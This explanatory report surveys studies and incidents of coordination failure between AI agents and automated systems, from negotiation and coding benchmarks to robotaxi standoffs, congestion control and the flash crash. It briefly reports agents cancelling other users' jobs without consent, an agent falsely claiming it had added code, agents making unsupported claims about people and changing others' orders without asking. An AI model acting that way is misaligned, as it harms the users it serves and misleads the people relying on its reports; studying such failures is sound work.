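Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found that mixed pairs of models did better than pairs of copies in a negotiation game, so unfamiliarity is not always a handicap. In the game, two agents draw on a common stock of materials, such as wood and stone, for private projects that earn different rewards. They exchange up to five messages each, then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither earns anything that round.

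The researchers varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. With no conflict, both agents could earn their maximum, but with strong conflict the pair could earn at most half of what they could have earned if each had the whole stock to itself. The table gives joint efficiency, which is the pair's reward as a share of the best possible.

| Pair | Strong conflict | Mild conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
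| Two GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% |

Mixed pairs did better than same-model pairs, reversing the usual gap between self-play and cross-play. Under strong conflict, mixed pairs averaged 72.5% and same-model pairs 62.9%, a lead of 9.6 points. The lead shrank to 5.0 points under mild conflict and 3.1 with none. Some of it only reflects a strong model making up for a weak one. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini provide the clearest evidence that pairing different models can itself help, because they did better together than either did with a copy of itself at every level of conflict.

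Their advantage came from avoiding wasted rounds. Under strong conflict, they ordered too much in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 22.7% for two GPT-5 minis and 30.0% for two Sonnets. Those rounds earn nothing, so dividing efficiency by the share of valid rounds gives the average for the rest:

mixed pair: 79.8/0.894 = 89%

two GPT-5 minis: 68.2/0.773 = 88%

two Sonnets: 63.7/0.700 = 91%

All three pairs did about equally well when their orders were valid. The mixed pair reached the best possible division no more often than the pair of GPT-5 minis.

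Yao and colleagues suggest that varied behaviour helps when goals conflict. One possible reason is that an agent that tends to give way works well with one that tends to hold firm. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of its partner's explicit proposals, while GPT-5 mini accepted only 21%. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it included only three models, none of them a flagship.

Differences between agents are most likely to help when the agents have to make different choices, as on the narrow road, or when one can catch the other's mistakes. More capable models may have less need of those differences in the first case. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well even in the two-player games that required copies to choose differently, where many open-weight models did badly. Among the open-weight models, size didn't predict success. But the ability to choose differently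 from a copy may not extend to larger groups, since copies of far more capable models still crowded onto one server in the job experiment described under the fifth view.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Most of these studies compare models that differ in both capability and training, and many of them test only copies. A better experiment would take an older and a newer model from each of six developers and test all 12 in every pairing, including with copies, in both seats. That gives 66 mixed pairs and 12 same-model pairs. In the notation of the cross-play matrix, the cost of being strangers for models i and j is

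cost = ½ × [M(i, i) + M(j, j)] − ½ × [M(i, j) + M(j, i)]

Some tasks should require agents to make matching choices and others should require different ones. Each agent should also be scored working alone, to check its basic ability. If shared common sense is enough for strangers to coordinate, the loss from working with strangers should shrink from older models to newer ones on tasks that require matching. If that loss stays the same while scores with copies rise, the newer models have become better only at working with copies of themselves.

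Even if more capable models lost less performance when working with strangers, this would not show that capability was responsible, because developers seldom disclose whether they trained a model for teamwork. The experiment therefore needs a second part, using open-weight models of several sizes. Researchers would train one version of each model with copies of itself, another with models from several developers, and a third for the same length of time on tasks it does alone. They would then test all three with models from developers not involved in the training. If the larger models trained alone did as well with these partners as those trained with other developers' models, capability would be enough. If, at every size, only the version trained with other developers' models did well, developers would have to train models deliberately to work with strangers.

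## Do messages and a designated leader prevent the failures?

In the lever game and the depot game, the agents couldn't talk to each other. Deployed agents often can, and their users could also put one of them in charge. Whether either helps depends on why the agents fail. Messages should solve most of the problem if each agent lacks something that another one knows. But if the agents already have the information and don't act on it, messages will do little, and the agents may need clearer instructions or someone to make decisions.

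### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that worked for different users but drew on one resource. Their 77 scenarios, 74 of which form a public benchmark called MAMUBench, cover four kinds of resource:

- Token budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent run a queue of jobs overnight, using one shared allowance of tokens, the units in which providers measure language-model use. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million.
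- Merge queue. Four programmers each want a code change tested and merged before a release, but the test machines can't check all four in time.
- Clinic calendar. Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. An agent has to move a routine appointment to make room, then rebook the patient it displaced.
- Group order. Up to 16 people share a food order or a trip, and one of them makes a special request, such as having only a side dish so that the others can spend more.

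The researchers compared a single coordinator, which received every user's request, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could send messages. The agents in a team were copies of one model and differed only in their instructions and in what their users told them.

The table gives results for two Claude models. Scores for the first two resources are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while rebooking anyone displaced. The last row is the share of special requests met in the final order.

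| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, messaging team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, messaging team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group order | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Messages helped. Silent teams rarely honoured a special request and scored only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) on the token budget. With messages, Opus 5 scored 30% on the token budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator, so messages closed only 40% of the gap between the silent team and the coordinator. For Sonnet 5, they closed a third of it.

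Some jobs earn nothing until a whole stage is complete, so if no agent gives way and the token budget is split evenly, every user can be left with unfinished work. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action on the jobs fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, which reduced the average number of active agents per team from 2.6 to 1.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

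The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because at least one agent was setting priorities. Users whose jobs were cancelled overnight would probably not consider this an improvement.

### When silence did as well as talk

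In the clinic, silent teams matched or beat messaging teams for four of the five models tested. Opus 5 teams handled 81.0% of urgent patients correctly when silent and 69.5% when messaging, on the same runs. Silence did little harm because agents could still share facts through notes on patients' records, but this doesn't explain why Opus 5 did worse with messages.

Messages also made no significant difference to success in a test of coding agents. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged both sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison,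 they also had one agent add both features.

GPT-5 succeeded on 315 tasks alone and 183 when two copies worked together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 307 alone and 168 as a pair. The abstract of the conference version of *CooperBench* gives an average drop of 30%, but the pooled figure in the full paper is 41%, with each difficulty level weighted equally. Without that weighting, the five models together had 46% fewer successes in pairs than alone (558 against 1,039). In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

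The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits. Edits conflicted in 29.4% of runs when the first message contained a plan, and in 51.5% otherwise. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one failed run, the agents divided the lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

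These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In Anthropic's game-building test, for example, Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its changes. *CooperBench* also paired only copies of the same model, so it measures how much performance drops when agents divide work, but not the further drop from working with an unfamiliar partner.

### Missing information

Agents sometimes fail because a fact doesn't reach them in time. In the group orders, an agent received messages only at its next turn and could place the order before reading them. Across four models, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but that agent could see it when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the ordering agent could see it and 19% to 36% when it couldn't.

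Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a rule, built into the ordering software, that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of the failed Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when rerun unchanged. This large difference shows that unread messages caused many of the failures.

An experiment on shared memory supports the missing-information explanation even more strongly. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two of the copies each had half of one problem. For instance, one could calculate 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. The researchers never mentioned other agents and described the store as part of each agent's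 own workspace, although all four shared it.

When the instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting", copies of GPT-6 Astra read each other's notes in 50 of 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description, got the same two numbers. The agents always checked the workspace at the start, when it was empty, but without the reminder they almost never checked again after their partner had written something.

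Sonnet 5 failed at an earlier step. Its copies wrote down their half of the answer in only about a fifth of runs, so there was usually nothing to find. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, both copies got the right answer in 48 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and all 50 in the other. Across nine models in the main study, agents that saw another agent's note in a list went on to read it in 493 of 501 runs.

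So these agents nearly always used the information once they saw it. It was also obvious how to use it, because each task specified the missing number and the calculation it belonged in. By contrast, an agent that receives a message about a planned change to a program has to work out what the change means for its own code.

### Information that agents had and didn't use

The clinic scenarios can separate the two explanations, because Paliskara and colleagues wrote each one in two versions. One invented patient, Dennis, takes the blood thinner warfarin and needs a test on the day he starts a certain kind of antibiotic. In one version, he explains all this in a single call. In the other, he asks only about the date of his next test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while calling about her inhaler.

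When a patient gives every fact in one call, missing medical facts can't explain why a team does worse than a coordinator. The table shows how far the messaging team trailed the coordinator in each version, in percentage points.

| Model | All facts in one call | Facts scattered over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
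| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

For the GPT models and Sonnet 5, most of the gap appeared only when the facts were scattered, which suggests that missing information caused it. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, the gap was about the same whether or not the facts were scattered, so their agents must have failed mainly for other reasons.

The transcripts support this reading for the Claude models. Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients with scattered facts in time. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run, and in 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all when it took its last action. Opus 5 often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. For Sonnet 5, any one agent had all the facts at some point in only 47% of the failed cases.

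More specific instructions solved most of the problem. The researchers told the agents not to put off an urgent patient with a later date or the waiting list, to act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both then scored higher than their coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but the coordinators had not received the new instructions and might have improved too.

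Instructions worked less well for group orders. House rules told agents to consult everyone before ordering and not to change another person's items without asking. With these rules, the share of requests honoured rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But agents still broke the rule about asking first. More than 90% of the edits that went against the special request and changed another person's items came before any message from that person's agent.

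Khatua and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read through 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

- Wrong expectations (42%). One agent clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- Broken commitments (32%). An agent didn't do what it had promised. In one run, an agent said it had added a check at agreed lines, but the code wasn't there after the merge.
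- Poor communication (26%). Agents left questions unanswered or failed to share what the other needed.

When an agent has wrong expectations, it has clearly failed to act on information, whereas poor communication leaves information missing. A broken commitment involves both problems, because one agent doesn't follow its own plan and its partner then relies on a false report. The partner couldn't check the report because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training models to distrust claims they can't verify may make coordination harder, because an agent in this position has to take its partner's word.

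Messages can also add false information. According to a Claude model that reviewed the transcripts, agents made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of the Opus 5 group-order runs and 53% of the Sonnet 5 runs. The researchers did not check these judgements against human ones.

### Combining two partial views

Pairs might also fail because two partial descriptions of a problem are hard for anyone to combine. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by extending the split-maze experiment to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven providers. As with the maze, two copies of a model each saw part of the puzzle, and a single agent with both partial views served as a control.

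The table shows average scores out of 1.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and maps | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relationships, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent lost little when it had to combine the views. On routes and maps, its score fell by 0.049, from 0.748 to 0.699. Dividing the work between two agents lowered the score by a further 0.273, to 0.426. This second drop is 85% of the total, and the equivalent shares for the other two types are 86% and 80%. Most of the difficulty therefore came from working through a conversation.

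The control doesn't show which part of the conversation went wrong, so Sun and colleagues looked for four steps that successful pairs usually took. In these pairs, the agents based their claims on something one of them could see, asked for facts they lacked, wrote out a combined picture, and had the receiving agent check the answer. About two-thirds of failed runs lacked at least two of these steps. In one failed maze, an agent wrote out a combined map with a wall on a certain square, then proposed a route through that square and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

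The researchers then added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each step, which together recovered about 38% of the loss. Removing only the instruction to check the answer reduced the recovery to 10%, and removing only the instruction to ask questions reduced it to 18%. These drops suggest that both missing and unused information contributed to the loss, although the margins of error overlap. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because two tables in the paper imply different increases in the average score, 0.079 and 0.037.

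Most pairs were two copies of the same model, but three combined GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with a stronger one. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352, for an average of 0.61. Sonnet 4.5 paired with nano scored 0.73 whichever model went first. By the formula in the previous section, the loss from pairing strangers is 0.61 − 0.73 = −0.12, so this pair showed no loss. The strong model may have made up for the weak one, and the test included no pairs of strong models from different developers.

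### What a leader repaired

Agents can share the same facts and still not know which of them should give way. In the two-server experiment, agents that all learned that the same server had recovered crowded onto it. A leader could prevent this by deciding for everyone.

Paliskara and colleagues tested a leader with the token budget by adding an agent that had no jobs of its own. In some teams, only the leader could change jobs. In others, it could only give advice, although the researchers had told the other agents to follow its decisions. Both kinds of leader raised the scores of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 teams of every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a leader beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with 16.

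Some of that advantage came from the leader's instructions. The researchers told the leader to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but they told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the leader's instructions might have done as well.

A leader without such guidance can do harm, as the merge queue shows. In the hardest scenario, the four code changes needed 130 minutes of testing and only 105 were available, so the best plan was to drop the least important change immediately. The table gives the value merged as a share of the value that plan would have merged.

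| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Messaging team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with an unguided leader | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the priority order, no leader | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order and to drop the last change, no leader | 83% | 95% |
| Leader and team told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Leader and team told the order, leader drops the last change | 95% | 96% |

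Opus 5 teams needed only to know the order of priority, and adding a leader to a team that knew it made the results much worse. Sonnet 5 teams also needed an explicit instruction to drop the last change, so they had been failing to act on the order. Each arrangement that included the order had only about five runs in this scenario, so differences such as 97% against 83% may be due to chance. But both models did well without a leader once they had the right instructions.

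Having a leader also made little difference to group orders. When only the leader could check out, 47.4% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 45.5% without a leader. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 29.4% and 30.3%. The leader could place an order while it still had unread messages, just as easily as any other agent could.

### Leaders for agents with different owners

Paliskara and colleagues warn that users can't count on having a leader in shared workspaces, particularly in unplanned systems. Their experiments also left out much of what would make it hard for different owners to set up a leader. Every user told their agent who the leader was and to follow the leader's decisions, and no agent came from a developer with a reason to ignore those instructions.

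A leader, like a queue, is realistic when the shared resource has an owner. A laboratory could give one agent sole control of the shared token budget, so the others would have to comply. No one has such authority over rival firms' delivery agents on a public road, and each firm would prefer a leader that favours its own vehicles.

Owners may also disagree about what the leader should aim for. The instruction that worked best for the token budget described giving a user nothing as a normal outcome. Colleagues in one laboratory might accept that if it helps the group, but a company that pays for a service probably wouldn't. As in the depot game, one owner might want the largest total while another wants the best result for whoever gets least.

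Even if they agreed on an aim, the leader would still need honest information. In the token-budget scenarios, users described their deadlines and the consequences of missing them, and the best plan treated those descriptions as true. Competing owners would have an incentive to call every job urgent, and a leader that ranked jobs by these claims would reward the owners who exaggerated most.

The rule that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages avoids many of these problems. The company that runs the ordering service can impose the rule on every agent, whoever built it, and the users don't have to agree on a leader or a definition of fairness. But the rule was designed for agents trying to complete the same order. An agent trying to stop a purchase could keep sending messages so that the buyer always had one left to read, and the service would need a time limit or a cap on messages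 to prevent this.

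## Have separately built systems failed together in actual use?

When systems fail in actual use, it is hard to tell whether they failed together or one of them was faulty, because nobody can rerun a traffic jam or a stock market crash with a different partner, as researchers can with an experiment. A useful test is to ask what would have happened if the other system had been absent or replaced by a competent person. If each system would have coped with a person, the combination caused the failure. A car that turns into the wrong lane has an ordinary fault, because it would block anyone coming the other way.

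One test of a joint failure is whether it would still have happened if the other system had been removed or replaced by a person. Removing the system is less informative, because any collision between two cars would be prevented by removing one of them. Replacing it with a person is more informative but usually involves guesswork. The answer is most certain for programs that follow simple written rules, since anyone can calculate what they would have done. Some of the clearest joint failures therefore involve internet protocols and pricing programs that nobody trained.

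If two copies of either system would have failed in the same way, separate development was probably not the cause.

### Driverless vehicles

In the October 2026 standoff in Austin, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on on a street with parked cars along both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab became involved. The person who filmed it said, as reported by 凤凰网, that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way. The cars moved back and forth several times without clearing the road. Herger (2026) includes the video in the blog post *First Robotaxi Triell* and adds that people had already seen standoffs between two robotaxis. Both accounts rest on the video, and neither includes an explanation from any of the three companies.

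The standoff probably passes the test. Any one of the cars could presumably have driven down the street alone, and 凤凰网 points out that human drivers settle such meetings with eye contact or a gesture. It blames the standoff on different companies' cars having no way to negotiate who goes first, which fits the fifth view, that the shared environment lacks rules. Herger's explanation is closer to the third view, that agents have practised with too few kinds of partner. He says the cars learned to deal with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. The video doesn't show which explanation is right. The cars also got stuck even though one was pushing forward and another was giving way, which should work on a narrow road. Perhaps the third car took up the space they needed.

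Cars from a single company get stuck too. Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* describes two Waymos that touched bumpers on a dead-end street in San Francisco and blocked the road, trapping a third behind them. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* describes about 20 cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, jamming a street, some of them facing each other. Cruise said that foot and vehicle traffic had been heavy. A robotaxi jam is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to interactions between different companies' cars, though these cases don't rule one out.

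Other meetings between rival companies' cars look more like ordinary faults:

- In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, while a second Waymo waited behind it. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relies on photos and an account from the Cybercab's passenger. A human driver would have met the same obstacle, although one might have found a way round it.
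- In February 2026, a driverless Tesla swerved to avoid a Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow lines as it turned onto the road. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths*, bases this on a video posted by an influencer. If the video is a fair record, one car made a mistake and the other handled it well.
- In 2015, Fortune (2015) repeated a Reuters report that a Google prototype had cut off a prototype from Delphi, a car-parts maker, and forced it to abandon a lane change. Delphi then denied that this had been a near miss. A car that gives up a lane change because the lane is no longer free has done what it should.

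These reports don't show how often such meetings go wrong, because people film robotaxis that block each other and ignore the ones that pass without trouble. The three Austin services had also overlapped for less than two months before the standoff, because Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public there on 4 September. Meetings between two companies' cars should increase roughly with the product of their fleet sizes, so doubling both fleets on the same streets would make them about four times as common.

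### The Waymo and the delivery robot

A collision in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024 is better documented. In its crash report to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, Waymo wrote that its car was turning right on a green light while a delivery robot was on the crosswalk against a steady red hand signal. The robot stopped in the road and the car began its turn. The robot then moved again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 miles per hour. The report is Waymo's own account, not an official finding of fault.

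The robot belonged to Serve Robotics. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reports that a remote human supervisor was controlling the robot, as was Serve's practice at intersections, so the collision did not involve two fully autonomous systems. The crash report lists damage to both machines, but TechCrunch wrote that neither was damaged.

Much of this looks like an ordinary fault, because a robot that crosses against the signal, stops and then starts again could surprise a human driver too. The car's part in the collision is less clear. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that the car had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object and had braked hard before contact, and that Waymo programs its cars to be more cautious around pedestrians. The car might therefore have given more room to a person who hesitated in the same place.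 That would partly support the third view, because a delivery robot moves like a pedestrian but is not one. The fifth view gets little support, since the crossing had a signal and the robot went against it.

Delivery robots from different makers can also meet in hospital corridors and at lifts. Because one organisation owns the building, it can impose a traffic system. Open-RMF, open-source software that originated in Singapore's hospitals, gives different makers' fleets a common schedule and helps them resolve conflicts over space. This puts the fifth view's remedy into practice, but it doesn't show how often robots blocked each other without the software.

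### Two ways of sharing an internet link

A computer that sends a file splits it into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets as they arrive. A congestion-control algorithm on the sending computer limits how much data can be on its way at once, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged. This limit is called the congestion window. When the window is what holds the sender back,

sending rate = congestion window / round-trip time

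Suppose a link carries 10 megabits per second, and a packet and its acknowledgement together take 40 milliseconds. The link is full when 10,000,000 × 0.04 = 400,000 bits are in transit, or about 33 packets of 1,500 bytes. A smaller window leaves part of the link idle, while a larger one makes the extra packets wait in a buffer at the router, which discards packets when the buffer is full.

Cubic, the older of the two algorithms, enlarges the window until a packet is lost, cuts the window by about 30%, and starts enlarging it again. If several Cubic senders share a link, the ones that lose packets slow down and leave room for the others. Slowing down after a loss is a convention in the sense of the second view, because a sender that does it gets a reasonable share of the link only if the others do it too.

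Google introduced BBR in 2016 to keep a link busy without creating a long queue. It continually estimates the link's speed and shortest round-trip time, and multiplies them to find how much data the link can hold. The first version did not slow down in response to lost packets, and it could have up to about twice that amount of data in transit. When it shares a link with Cubic, Cubic fills the buffer, packets are lost, and Cubic slows down while BBR keeps sending up to its limit.

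BBR carries about 40% of internet traffic by volume, according to an estimate cited by Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*. They tested a formula that Ware and colleagues had published in 2019 for the share of the link left to all the Cubic connections together:

Cubic's share = 1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

Here X is the buffer size as a multiple of what the link can hold, q is the buffer size in packets, and N is the number of BBR connections. The formula here omits a term that slightly reduces BBR's share to account for BBR's regular pauses to remeasure the round-trip time.

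On the link in the example, a buffer four times the link's capacity holds about 133 packets. With one BBR connection, the combined Cubic share is 0.5 − 0.125 − 0.03 = 0.345, which leaves BBR about 65%. The formula does not include the number of Cubic connections, so if there are ten, each gets about 3.5% and the single BBR connection still gets about 65%, or 19 times as much. An equal split would give each of the eleven connections about 9%.

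Sarpkaya and colleagues ran the algorithms on a test network for 1,000 seconds at a time and measured the final part of each run. Against a single connection using Cubic or Reno, another algorithm that responds to losses, the formula's typical error was about 7 percentage points. The first version of BBR took more than its fair share when the buffer was small and less when it was large.

Google has since changed how BBR responds to losses. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) compared the three versions of BBR, each sharing the same wireless network with Cubic.

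| BBR version | Main change | Speeds when sharing with Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | – | BBR often above 7.5 megabits per second, Cubic below 5 |
| 2 (2019) | Slows down after losses and keeps less data on the way | BBR sometimes below 2 |
| 3 (2023) | Searches longer for spare capacity | Each in turn rises towards 7.5 while the other falls to 2 or 3 |

In these tests, the second version of BBR overcorrected. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that it got less than its fair share against Cubic with both small and large buffers. Cubic keeps filling the buffer, and the resulting losses hold BBR's limit down. Earlier tests in *An Evaluation of BBR and its variants* (2019) found that the second version split the link almost evenly, so the result depends on the network. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) concludes that versions 2 and 3 fixed an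 instability in the first but still don't divide a link evenly. It also finds that version 3 is aggressive enough to take more than its share.

BBR and Cubic meet the test for a joint failure more clearly than any of the road cases. Cubic connections can share a link with each other, but they lose bandwidth to BBR connections, which don't slow down when Cubic does. However, BBR connections also have problems when they share a link with each other. Several version 2 connections together cause longer queues than intended, and version 3 connections that start at different times share bandwidth unevenly.

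The case supports both the second view and the fifth. BBR broke a convention that older algorithms relied on, and an ordinary router has no rule for dividing its link among connections. Some routers keep a separate queue for each connection and serve the queues in turn, so an aggressive sender mostly delays itself. Engineers wrote both algorithms by hand, so training played no part in the problem. Some engineers have since proposed that a new algorithm be deployed only if its harm to existing traffic stays within a set limit. These measurements come from test networks, so they show what happens when the two algorithms share a link but not how many people have had slow downloads as a result.

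### A book for $23 million

On 8 April 2011, two Amazon sellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book by Peter Lawrence. One, profnath, was asking $1,730,045.91, and the other, bordeebook, was asking $2,198,177.95. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the prices and explained them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's.

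Starting from bordeebook's price, one round goes

profnath: 0.9983 × $2,198,178 = $2,194,441

bordeebook: 1.270589 × $2,194,441 = $2,788,233

Each round therefore multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, an increase of about 27% a day. After ten rounds, bordeebook's price is $2,198,178 × 1.2684^10, or about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and then bordeebook's fell to $134.97. At 27% a day, a price of $134.97 would reach $23.7 million in about 51 days.

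Eisen guessed at sensible reasons for both rules. The first seller probably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. The second may not have had a copy and may have planned to buy one from the first if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin.

In this case, the result of the test can be calculated. Against a person who kept the price at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and stayed there, and bordeebook would have charged $127.06. Prices kept rising only because each seller set its price as a multiple of the other's and the product of the two multipliers was above 1.

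Neither pricing rule could be judged safe without knowing the rival's, and two sellers using the same rule would not necessarily have done better. Two using the 0.9983 rule would have cut their prices by about 0.3% a round, and two using the 1.270589 rule would have raised theirs by 61% a round.

The case supports the fifth view better than the first, since Amazon could have stopped the spiral by rejecting absurd prices. Each program did keep changing the other's surroundings, as in the first view, but neither was learning, and the rules stayed the same throughout. Either seller could also have prevented the spiral by setting a maximum price. The lack of one was an ordinary fault in both programs that did no visible harm until they interacted.

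### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The group's selling program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

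High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had not yet absorbed the program's earlier sales.

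A simplified calculation shows why volume was a poor guide. Suppose other people trade U contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times in total. If the program sells 9% of all trading, its sales settle at

0.09U/(1 − 0.09k)

With U = 10,000 and k = 1, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If fast traders pass each contract around until k = 6, it sells about 1,960 a minute, although no new long-term buyers have arrived. Once k exceeds about 11, its rate of selling keeps rising.

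The regulators found that E-Mini prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price then stabilised and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling as traders withdrew. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from those securities' values moments earlier, with some prices as low as a penny.

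The importance of the selling program is disputed. The exchange pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume, and that the fund sold more than half of them while prices were recovering. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. US prosecutors pointed to another possible cause in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

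The same fund group had earlier sold as many contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes. This partial comparison suggests that one badly chosen rule may have caused much of the trouble, and that rule would have been risky in a nervous market whoever was buying. But with slower human traders on the other side, volume would probably have risen less, and the program would have sold more slowly. The crash is best described as an ordinary fault that other programs amplified.

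The crash supports the fifth view more than the other four, because the exchange stopped the fall in the E-Mini by pausing trading for everyone, without changing any firm's program. The main known fault was again in a rule that people wrote. Some regulators now require firms to test trading algorithms before using them.

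## What can tests before deployment catch?

A test can reveal a clash only if the test partner differs from the agent in the way that causes the clash. If the seller profnath had tested its pricing rule against a copy of itself, it would have seen prices fall slowly instead of spiraling upward as they did with bordeebook's rule. The most revealing partners are also the hardest to get, because a developer can start another copy of its own agent in seconds but may not see a rival's next version before release.

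### Copies with different jobs

Copies of one model with different instructions are the easiest partners to arrange. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five small simulated workplaces for such copies, each with staff roles, written policies, permissions and a complete log of the agents' actions.

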